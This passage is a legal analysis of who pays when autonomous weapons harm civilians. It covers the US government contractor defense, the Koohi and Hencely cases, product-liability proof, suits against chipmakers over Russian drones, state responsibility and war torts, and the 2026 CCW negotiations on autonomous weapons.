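Scalia's main reason was that choosing a military design means trading safety against combat effectiveness. Congress had kept that choice out of court when the government builds its own equipment, and he saw little sense in letting a jury second-guess it when a contractor does the building. Contractors would also raise their prices to cover damages, so the government would end up paying anyway. The first two conditions ensure that an official considered the feature in dispute. The third removes a contractor's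 incentive to hide risks for fear of losing the contract. The defense applies to suits by civilians as well as soldiers, and Scalia's example was a civilian suing over the noise of a fighter jet's engines.

A maker can use the defense even if it produced the design itself. Boyle's father had proposed a rule under which a contractor that took an active part in the design would lose protection unless it warned of the risks and pointed out alternatives. Scalia thought this would discourage contractors from contributing their expertise. A company that wrote every line of a weapon's targeting software could therefore qualify if the government really approved the code.

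Justice William Brennan, dissenting, doubted that government approval of a design would mean much. An official might approve it with little review and never notice a defect, and the manufacturer would be protected however obvious the defect was, as long as the manufacturer had missed it too. He also objected that Congress had declined to pass bills protecting contractors, and that the U.S. Supreme Court should not protect them instead. That objection has persisted, and *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025) describes numerous critics who find the ruling inconsistent with Scalia's usual hostility to judge-made law.

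### Koohi and the Aegis system

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with a computerised air-defense system called Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives of some of the dead sued the government for negligence and the makers of Aegis for design defects that they said had contributed to the mistake. The case is the closest American precedent for suing the makers of a targeting system, although the attack was not autonomous because sailors decided to fire.

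The relatives lost both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the combatant activities exception protected the government even though Congress had not declared war. The court gave three reasons for the exception: fear of lawsuits should not make troops cautious in combat; war deliberately harms so many people that it would be odd to compensate only the few harmed by carelessness; and few Americans would want to punish service members for injuries they caused while defending their own lives.

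The companies had no immunity of their own, but the Ninth Circuit extended the exception to them. It held that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force, and that making the manufacturers liable would create such a duty. *Boyle* would have required the judges to ask whether the Navy had approved the features the relatives complained about, but they did not. Human Rights Watch cites a later case in which a court used the same exception to protect the maker of a missile that hit friendly forces near the Kuwait–Saudi Arabia border.

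Most of the court's reasons apply better to sailors than to engineers. An engineer designing a targeting display has months to be careful, and the Navy wants him to be. A company is also not acting to save its own life. The objection to singling out a few victims for compensation does apply to manufacturers, but it concerns who deserves compensation in war and has little bearing on who should build weapons carefully.

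### Hencely and the Bagram bombing

In November 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, detonated a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield, then the largest American base in Afghanistan. He killed five people and wounded 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had tried to question Nayeb as he walked toward a Veterans Day race, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries.

Nayeb worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, an American company. The Army required Fluor to hire Afghans where possible, and it had cleared Nayeb despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. But Army investigators put most of the blame on Fluor. It had let Nayeb borrow tools he did not need for his job, and he used them to make the bomb. On the day of the attack he went undetected for nearly an hour, although the base's rules required him to have an escort.

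Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law and lost in the lower courts. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeal court, barred claims arising from a contractor's part in combatant activities under military command, even if the contractor had disobeyed instructions. Six U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected that rule in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* on 22 April 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do the very thing the claimant complains of. Any similar protection for combat would cover only conduct that a court could fairly treat as the military's own. The Army had neither ordered nor authorised Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised, so the suit could continue. No court has yet found Fluor liable.

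Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution gives control of war exclusively to the federal government and leaves no room for state injury law. He predicted that the trial would examine the Army's decisions, because Fluor planned to blame the Army for letting Nayeb onto the base. Lawyers could question commanders under oath and demand sensitive documents. Thomas replied that courts have awarded damages over wartime acts since the early republic. In 1804 the U.S. Supreme Court made a Navy captain pay for seizing a Danish ship under orders that went beyond what Congress had allowed.

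### What remains of contractors' immunity

*Mind the Gap* described manufacturers as immune from civil claims over wartime acts. That reasonably summarized the lower courts' rulings in 2015 but is now wrong as a general statement. Human Rights Watch also called immunity "an almost insurmountable hurdle" and civil liability "virtually impossible", partly because of the wartime rule, so those claims are now too strong. Its account of the government's own immunity still holds, as do the three *Boyle* conditions. But it predicted that makers would escape liability because the military would play an important part in developing such complex weapons, and general involvement is not enough, since an official must have considered the feature that caused the harm.

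*Boyle* still governs disputes over weapon design after *Hencely*, since Fluor was providing services and nobody challenged a design. The effect on *Koohi* is less clear, and neither opinion discusses that case. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone* (2026) says the tests used by the Third, Fourth and D.C. Circuits no longer stand, but does not mention the Ninth. A manufacturer could argue that *Koohi* concerned people the military had deliberately fired at, whereas Hencely was an American soldier hurt by a contractor's disobedience. The relatives of someone killed by a badly designed weapon could reply that the military chose to fire but did not choose the defect. The relatives have the better argument under Thomas's test, which depends on whose conduct the claimant is challenging.

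Autonomy further helps plaintiffs. The Vincennes' captain mistakenly decided to attack that particular aircraft. But when an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a target, the military may have decided only to launch the weapon against something else. If the weapon was supposed to avoid buses, the attack is hard to describe as the military's own decision. Thomas also assumed, without deciding, that the combatant activities exception can protect contractors at all. Congress could settle the matter, as it did when it shielded contractors in the atomic weapons testing programme.

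### An invented example: the 2% classifier

Suppose the US Army buys an autonomous weapon whose software classifies vehicles as military or civilian. The contract allows the software to misclassify up to 2% of civilian vehicles as military. The weapon then destroys a civilian minibus. Much of a case against the manufacturer would depend on what the Army approved.

If the classifier meets the 2% error rate, the family cannot argue that 2% was too high. The Army chose that rate, presumably because a stricter setting would have missed more enemy vehicles, and *Boyle* protects this kind of trade-off. But the family might argue that the maker should have added a second check before firing. Scalia gave the example of an air conditioner whose buyer specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. State law can still require a safety feature, because the manufacturer can include it and still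 meet the contract. An error rate is much like a cooling capacity, so a maker that wants protection would need the Army to approve the software's safeguards as well as its error rate.

If the classifier runs at 6%, it does not conform to the specification, so the defense fails. The maker might answer that the software scored 2% in the agreed tests and got worse only in fog, so the result could depend on whether the contract specified the conditions in which the 2% limit applied. The family would also have to show that the excess errors caused this death. Out of 1,000 civilian vehicles, the software wrongly marks 60, and a compliant version would have marked 20. If those 20 are among the 60, the chance that a given mistake was avoidable is two in three, which exceeds the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts usually apply. At an error rate of 3%, the chance would be only one in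 three. Judges are wary of relying on statistics alone, so running the recorded images through a compliant version to see whether it also marked the minibus would be more convincing.

Suppose the classifier has an average error rate of 2%, but the maker knew that nearly all its mistakes involved minibuses and did not tell the Army. The maker loses the defense because it withheld a known danger. If it had never checked, it would have had nothing to disclose, and Brennan identified this weakness in the defense. The Army can reduce the problem by writing detailed tests into the contract, since *Hencely* makes it harder for a contractor to claim protection after skipping something it promised to do.

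Finally, the Army might have ordered the same product from a catalogue. Scalia said that a buyer who orders stock helicopters by model number has no significant interest in which way the hatches open, so the defense would generally be unavailable. This could matter for cheap drones assembled from commercial parts and software. In all four versions, though, the maker could still try to rely on *Koohi* if the strike happened in combat.

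### Proving that the weapon was defective

If the family overcame immunity, they would still have to win under products liability, the law on harm from defective goods. Human Rights Watch expected them to lose there too. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a faulty weld. The organisation reported that courts did not seem to have applied the concept to software, because making software does not involve manufacturing anything tangible.

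The law on software has since changed. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a products liability claim over the chatbot app Character.AI go ahead, treating the app as a product as far as the claim concerned its design. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software. But manufacturing defects in software are still hard to find, because every copy of a program is normally identical and an error in all of them looks like a design defect. A corrupted update would more clearly be a manufacturing defect, and a classifier that exceeds the error rate allowed in its contract might also be one.

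Human Rights Watch also argued that a civilian's death does not prove a defect. A court can infer a defect when a car's brakes fail, but international humanitarian law allows some incidental civilian deaths, so a weapon might kill a civilian while working as intended. This is still true of a single death with no other evidence. A defect is easier to infer if the weapon's log shows that it labelled a minibus as a tank, or if it flew into an apartment building on its way to a propane tank, as the Molniya apparently did in Zaporizhzhia, because nobody designs a weapon to do either.

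American courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect. Courts have found airbags and cruise control too complicated for this test, and it would work no better for targeting software. Under the second, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, often by comparing it with a safer alternative. In 2015, Human Rights Watch thought that there would be few similar weapons to compare. This objection has weakened, because an earlier version of the software or the same classifier on a stricter setting could serve as the alternative. A stricter setting would miss more real targets, however, and the maker would raise the *Boyle* defense again by arguing that the Army had chosen that balance. Human Rights Watch's concern about the cost of expert witnesses remains as valid as it was then.

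The European directive makes proof easier. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one after an obvious malfunction, or where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The directive applies to products placed on the European market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Unlike the EU's AI Act, which exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, it has no exclusion for weapons, so a company that sells an autonomous weapon to a European army is probably covered. It also has no equivalent of the government contractor defense.

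A manufacturer can still escape liability in Europe if the defect results from complying with legal requirements or, in most EU member states, if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. Another country's law might govern a claim by a victim outside Europe, and no court has decided how much safety a bystander is entitled to expect from a weapon. Even so, a claimant in Europe may have an easier case to prove than one in America, so Human Rights Watch's generalization from America to all other countries no longer looks sound.

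### Whether makers should pay

The case for liability is that makers control the design and most of the testing, so they are better placed than a soldier, and far better placed than a victim, to find out that a classifier mistakes minibuses for military vehicles. If they have to pay for such mistakes, they have a reason to look for them.

Scalia answered that the government would pay in the end. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) quotes David Panzer, a lawyer for government contractors, who expects companies to raise their prices to cover any uninsured risk or to ask the government to cover their losses. Higher prices may not be a bad result, because an army that has to pay more for a weapon that kills more bystanders has a reason to buy a safer one, and a careful manufacturer can undercut a careless one. A government promise to cover all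 losses would be worse, because taxpayers would pay and manufacturers would lose that incentive to make safer weapons.

Alito pointed out that when a contractor and the military are both at fault, South Carolina law may unfairly make the contractor pay all the compensatory damages, because the military is immune. A software company could have to pay for harm caused partly by a commander who sent its weapon somewhere unsuitable. Courts could avoid this by making each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, but victims would then get no compensation for the military's share.

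Whether courts would be judging military choices depends on the claim. A jury would be judging one if it had to decide whether the Army should have accepted a 2% error rate, but deciding whether a product's actual rate was 6%, or whether an engineer had concealed a test result, is a more ordinary task. Even then, the evidence might be secret. Alito warned that the government might have to invoke its privilege to withhold state secrets, and target lists and classifier tests are probably more sensitive than the escort rules at Bagram. Secrecy can also hurt the defendant. Bloomberg Law reports that CACI, a contractor facing torture claims by former detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, argued unsuccessfully that the Army's use of the privilege had denied it a fair trial.

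These difficulties are good reasons to bar suits over risks that the military knowingly accepted, but much weaker reasons to protect a maker that failed to meet its specification or hid a fault. Such a maker's best remaining defense is *Koohi*.

### Suits over parts in Russian weapons

These defenses concern only weapons that the US government bought or used. US courts cannot practically reach the Russian manufacturer of the Molniya, but they can reach American companies that make components, and Ukrainian civilians have begun to sue those companies.

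On 10 December 2025, Ukrainian plaintiffs filed five suits in Dallas against Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser Electronics. *Major US Chipmakers Face Dallas Lawsuit for Allegedly Powering Russian Missile Attacks on Ukraine* (Kohanets, 2025) reports that they accuse the companies of negligence over chips that ended up in Russian missiles and Iranian-made drones. In a complaint quoted by The Texas Lawbook, they allege that the companies had "extensive notice" that weapons programmes were obtaining their products and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. They do not allege that the chips were defective.

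The companies had the cases moved to federal court, where Judge Sidney Fitzwater heard their request for dismissal in May 2026. They apparently argued, among other things, that the plaintiffs had sued too late, since Curriden (2026) describes a lawyer for the plaintiffs replying that war suspends the deadline. *Judge: Ukrainian Plaintiffs Failed to Plead Causation Against TI, Tech Firms* (Curriden, 2026) reported on 1 July that the companies had won on a different point, because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the companies' conduct caused their injuries and so had failed to state a valid claim.

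In August, a second group of Ukrainians sued Ubiquiti, a New York maker of networking equipment, in federal court in Manhattan. They allege that Russia's drone campaign relied on the company's long-range wireless links, according to TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine*. In *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War in Ukraine*, the law firm Littler thinks more suits against technology companies may follow.

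Causation would be just as difficult to prove in a suit against Nvidia over the Zaporizhzhia strike. Resellers and several Russian parties stood between the company and the three deaths. The families would have to trace the Jetson module to a particular sale, show that Nvidia should have stopped that sale, and persuade a court that the drone would not have flown without it. The last step would be especially hard because Russia gets similar modules through other channels.

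## Making the state pay: state responsibility, war torts and the 2026 Geneva text

The families in Zaporizhzhia would have much less to prove against Russia than against Nvidia. They would not need to trace a module through its resellers or find out which engineer knew what. Under the rules of state responsibility, a state that breaks international law must repair the damage. A claimant must show that the conduct was the state's own (attribution), that it broke a rule (breach), and what the state owes as a result (reparation).

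### Attribution, breach and reparation

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders. If a Russian unit launched the Molniya, the strike was Russia's act. If the manufacturer's engineers launched it as a trial, Ukraine would have to show that Russia had instructed or controlled them. It makes no difference that software picked the point of impact. Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon's actions are attributable to the state that fields it, whether lawyers compare the weapon to a rifle or to a soldier.

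Which rule Russia may have broken depends on the target. Attackers may not aim at civilian objects, and they must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. If the gas station was civilian, Russia broke the first rule by sending a drone to destroy it. If the station fuelled military vehicles, Ukraine could still argue that Russia broke the second by flying a drone that could not reliably avoid an apartment building.

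Reisman's *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* takes the classic statement on reparation from the 1928 Chorzów Factory case, which held that a state that has acted illegally must, as far as it can, restore the situation that would probably have existed if it had not. Treaties of 1907 and 1977 apply the same principle to war. Since nobody can undo three deaths, Russia would owe money and perhaps an acknowledgement or apology.

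None of this requires a guilty individual. The duty to take precautions depends on what a reasonable attacker would have done. Purpose does matter to the rule against attacking civilian objects, but a tribunal could infer it from the pattern of strikes on gas stations without identifying the official who chose the targets.

### Accidents, immunity and collection

The law of war permits some attacks that kill civilians, and it excuses reasonable mistakes. *The Case for War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) quotes the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, under which "mere poor military judgment" does not by itself violate the duty to take precautions. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Hathaway and Squires, 2026) makes the general point that states must compensate civilians for unlawful harm but not for lawful harm. If an army tests a drone thoroughly and aims it at an ammunition depot, but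 a rare fault sends it into a house, the army may owe the occupants nothing.

Russia would have more trouble using this excuse than a state that is fighting lawfully, because Russia's invasion was itself unlawful. In November 2022 the UN General Assembly recognised that Russia must make reparation for the injuries its wrongful acts cause. Ukraine can argue that the deaths in Zaporizhzhia followed from the invasion, whether or not this launch also broke the law of war.

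For Ukrainians, the harder problem is collecting reparations. States traditionally claim these from each other. As Crootof points out, they often sign away their citizens' claims in peace treaties, and a government that receives money need not pass it on. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. When Crootof wrote in 2016, 72 of the UN's 193 members had accepted its jurisdiction in general, but Russia, China, France and the United States had not.

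Victims who sue a foreign state in a national court usually face state immunity, the rule that one state's courts may not judge another state's official acts. The leading case is *Germany v. Italy* (2012). Italian courts had allowed claims against Germany by victims of Nazi crimes, including Luigi Ferrini, whom German forces deported in 1944 for forced labour. The International Court of Justice ruled by twelve votes to three that Italy had violated Germany's immunity. It held that immunity covers what armed forces do during a conflict, even on the territory of the state whose courts hear the claim, and no matter how grave the crimes. It also held that immunity does not depend on whether the victims have another way to get compensation.

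Ukraine's Supreme Court refused in 2022 to grant Russia immunity for war damage. But a family that wins its case in Kyiv still has to find Russian property it can seize, and a separate immunity protects most state property abroad. Hathaway, Mills and Poston (2023) warn in *War Reparations* that some plans to make Russia pay would themselves breach international law by violating sovereign immunity.

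Ukraine and its partners are building a special route for claims against Russia. A Register of Damage, created in 2023, records claims, including those by individuals for the death of a close relative. A convention that opened for signature in December 2025 would add a Claims Commission to decide them. The convention covers only Russia's internationally wrongful acts and needs 25 ratifications, according to Just Security (2026). Estonia, Latvia and Ukraine had ratified it by the end of April 2026, and the Dutch treaty database's entry, Verdragenbank's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine*, also lists Iceland, Ireland and the EU. The commission could award compensation but would have no money of its own to pay it. ASIL, the American Society of International Law, notes that the convention only anticipates the possibility of a compensation fund.

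### Crootof's war torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. In 2016 Crootof, an American law professor, proposed that states recognise "war torts", which she defined as serious violations of international humanitarian law that create state responsibility. The same act could be both a war tort and a war crime, just as an assault can be both a tort and a crime.

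She wanted strict liability for autonomous weapons, meaning that the state pays however careful it was. A claimant would have to show that the state's weapon caused the harm and that the harm amounted to a serious violation, but not that anyone acted intentionally, recklessly or carelessly. The state would have a defence if it could prove that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

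Courts already apply strict liability to activities, such as blasting, that stay dangerous however carefully people do them. Her main argument for extending it to autonomous weapons is that it would affect how often armies use them. Suppose a well-tested drone kills a bystander once in every 1,000 flights. If the state pays only for carelessness, 10,000 flights cost it nothing in compensation. If it is strictly liable, it can expect to pay for ten deaths, which gives it a reason to fly less, or to fly where there are fewer bystanders.

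However, the 2016 proposal covers only serious violations, and if the law excuses a reasonable mistake, the drone's ten victims may not have suffered any violation. Crootof closed this gap in 2022 by proposing that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict, whatever the weapon. This would help far more people but cost states far more, and she left open what standard of liability and what defences should apply.

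Crootof would make states pay because they decide whether to buy these weapons and where to use them, and because they can afford to. In her scheme the state stands in for the designers, manufacturers, programmers and soldiers together, so a victim does not have to work out which of them made the mistake. This greatly helps a victim whose only evidence is a wrecked drone. But the company that trained the classifier, and knows most about its faults, would pay the victim nothing. A state willing to fix this could write contracts that make the manufacturer reimburse it for defects.

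As evidence that states might agree to such proposals, Crootof cites Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. The United States offered the families compensation within days and settled Iran's case for $61.8 million in 1996, but never admitted fault. The United States also paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq, or to their families, between 2001 and early 2007. Crootof infers that governments mind blame more than they mind paying. She may be right, but the United States could have refused to make any of these payments, and a treaty would remove that choice.

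Crootof acknowledges that states have avoided similar liability for cross-border pollution for decades. She expects weapons to be different because the public will demand that someone be held accountable after a machine commits a massacre, and courts will stretch criminal law if no civil remedy exists. There is little sign of this yet, given the lack of prosecutions that Bo reports.

### Whether payment is accountability

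Human Rights Watch objects that no-fault compensation is no substitute for punishing the guilty. It was writing about manufacturers, but the objection applies at least as well to states. Human Rights Watch also argues that punishing individuals helps to avoid collective blame. That is awkward for Crootof, because taxpayers would fund a state's payments whether or not they supported the war.

Crootof answers that war torts would work alongside criminal trials. If somebody acted intentionally or recklessly, prosecutors should charge them. If nobody did, there is no guilty party to condemn, and a conviction would be unjust and would discredit international criminal law. In *The Case for War Torts*, she adds that compensation can meet victims' need for acknowledgement and respect.

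This is a good answer for accidents, because Human Rights Watch's alternative, short of a ban, would leave those victims with nothing. It is less convincing when nobody yet knows whether a death was an accident. A government that has paid may feel free to stop investigating, and the Iran Air families received money without the acknowledgement that Crootof hopes for. One of her suggested designs, modelled on the September 11 victims' compensation fund, would reduce this problem by letting claimants choose between a quick payment and a suit that establishes what happened.

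### The accountability clauses in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. A group of governmental experts (GGE) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the result would be legally binding. Box V of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, deals with accountability.

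Its opening clause makes "States, parties to armed conflict, and individuals" responsible for their decisions about these weapons, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This responsibility covers the weapon's whole life cycle, including design and testing. States must ensure individual accountability, operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction, and have an internal procedure for investigating incidents. The wording is weaker for training, instructions and controls that operators can understand, which states "should" provide.

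Box V does not mention companies. Its opening clause covers individuals, including programmers, but only "in accordance with applicable international law", so a programmer whom Article 30 of the Rome Statute would protect today would still be protected. A state could meet its duty to suppress violations by regulating its arms manufacturers, but the clause does not require this. The internal investigations would be of limited use to victims, because the draft does not require states to publish the results or pay anyone.

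The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting the following week that the agreed elements included measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs, according to a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises the final report for assigning no responsibility to the technology companies that build the systems.

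### The November 2026 outcome

The report then went to the CCW's Review Conference in November. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, says that by August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

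*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by an advocate of a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the last night. It describes a text at about two in the morning that would have had states "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening earlier drafts. Russia's reported objections fit its view that existing law is enough. Its delegate had repeated that view in September, adding that each state should decide for itself how to keep humans in control.

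Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". It keeps the talks going but changes nothing for victims. Even a binding version of Box V would mostly have restated duties that Russia already has.

### The Red Cross and the Pentagon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that goes beyond existing law. It has long held that people who plan and carry out attacks have duties under the law of war that they cannot hand to a machine. Its proposals therefore concentrate on what people must be able to foresee and control before they launch a weapon. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends draft requirements that a weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability matters most for liability, because an investigator who cannot reconstruct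 what a weapon did will struggle to show who was at fault.

The ICRC, repeating a position paper of December 2025, finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawful harm. It would ban weapons that people trigger by their presence and limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A gas station is not military by nature, even when an army refuels there, so the rule would have made the Molniya's targets unlawful regardless of who was using the station. The December draft contained a restriction of this kind, but the version the experts received in the summer did not.

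The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual also says that the law binds the people who use a weapon, so it does not require the weapon itself to make legal judgements. Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous testing and, for many systems, approval by senior officials, but it does not require a person to approve each target. The directive is internal policy, so it gives victims no right to sue.

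It is unclear how firmly the department still holds to that standard. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January 2026 memo on military AI "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. But contract terms that OpenAI published at the end of February still cited the directive, so the memo does not seem to have repealed it.

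The department had also begun to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk, but he did not reject the weapons in principle and offered to work with the department on improving reliability. Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in weapons without human involvement, but that the law already set the limits and a supplier should not dictate military decisions. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI signed a contract soon afterwards.

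The Pentagon's argument also bears on liability, though its officials did not say so. If the customer alone decides how to use a model, there is a stronger case for making the customer, rather than the supplier, pay when that use kills somebody. A supplier that publicly warned that its product was unfit for the purpose would also be in a strong position under *Boyle*, which protects contractors who disclose the dangers they know about. Suppliers that accept every lawful use and say nothing about reliability deserve less sympathy.

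### Proposals for company duties

Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty to impose liability on the companies that build these weapons, as well as enforceable duties on the states that field them. He argues that once jamming cuts a drone off from its operator, only the choices people made before launch remain relevant, and that companies guard the details of their systems as commercial secrets. Developers make many of those choices, which is a good reason to include them. But his article does not specify whether the liability would be criminal or civil, or whether a company that had taken all reasonable care would still have to pay.

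The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has proposed a milder measure, a set of voluntary guidelines for companies called the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*. UNIDIR launched it with the UN human rights office at a 2026 summit on military AI. The framework covers decisions about design, data, testing and support after delivery. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, argues that states need such a shared framework because companies make the choices that shape military AI long before anyone deploys it.

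Companies also remain involved after delivery. SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026) predicts that many AI products will need constant monitoring and updates from their suppliers during use, and that some armed forces will depend on suppliers' advice because they do not fully understand what they have bought. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, warn that states may come to rely too heavily on industry to make military AI "lawful by design".

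Voluntary guidelines would not create a claim for a bereaved family, but they could help a family that already had one, because courts often look at an industry's own standards when deciding whether a company was careless. A manufacturer that endorsed a guideline on realistic testing, and then shipped a drone it had never flown near buildings, would struggle to show that it had been careful.
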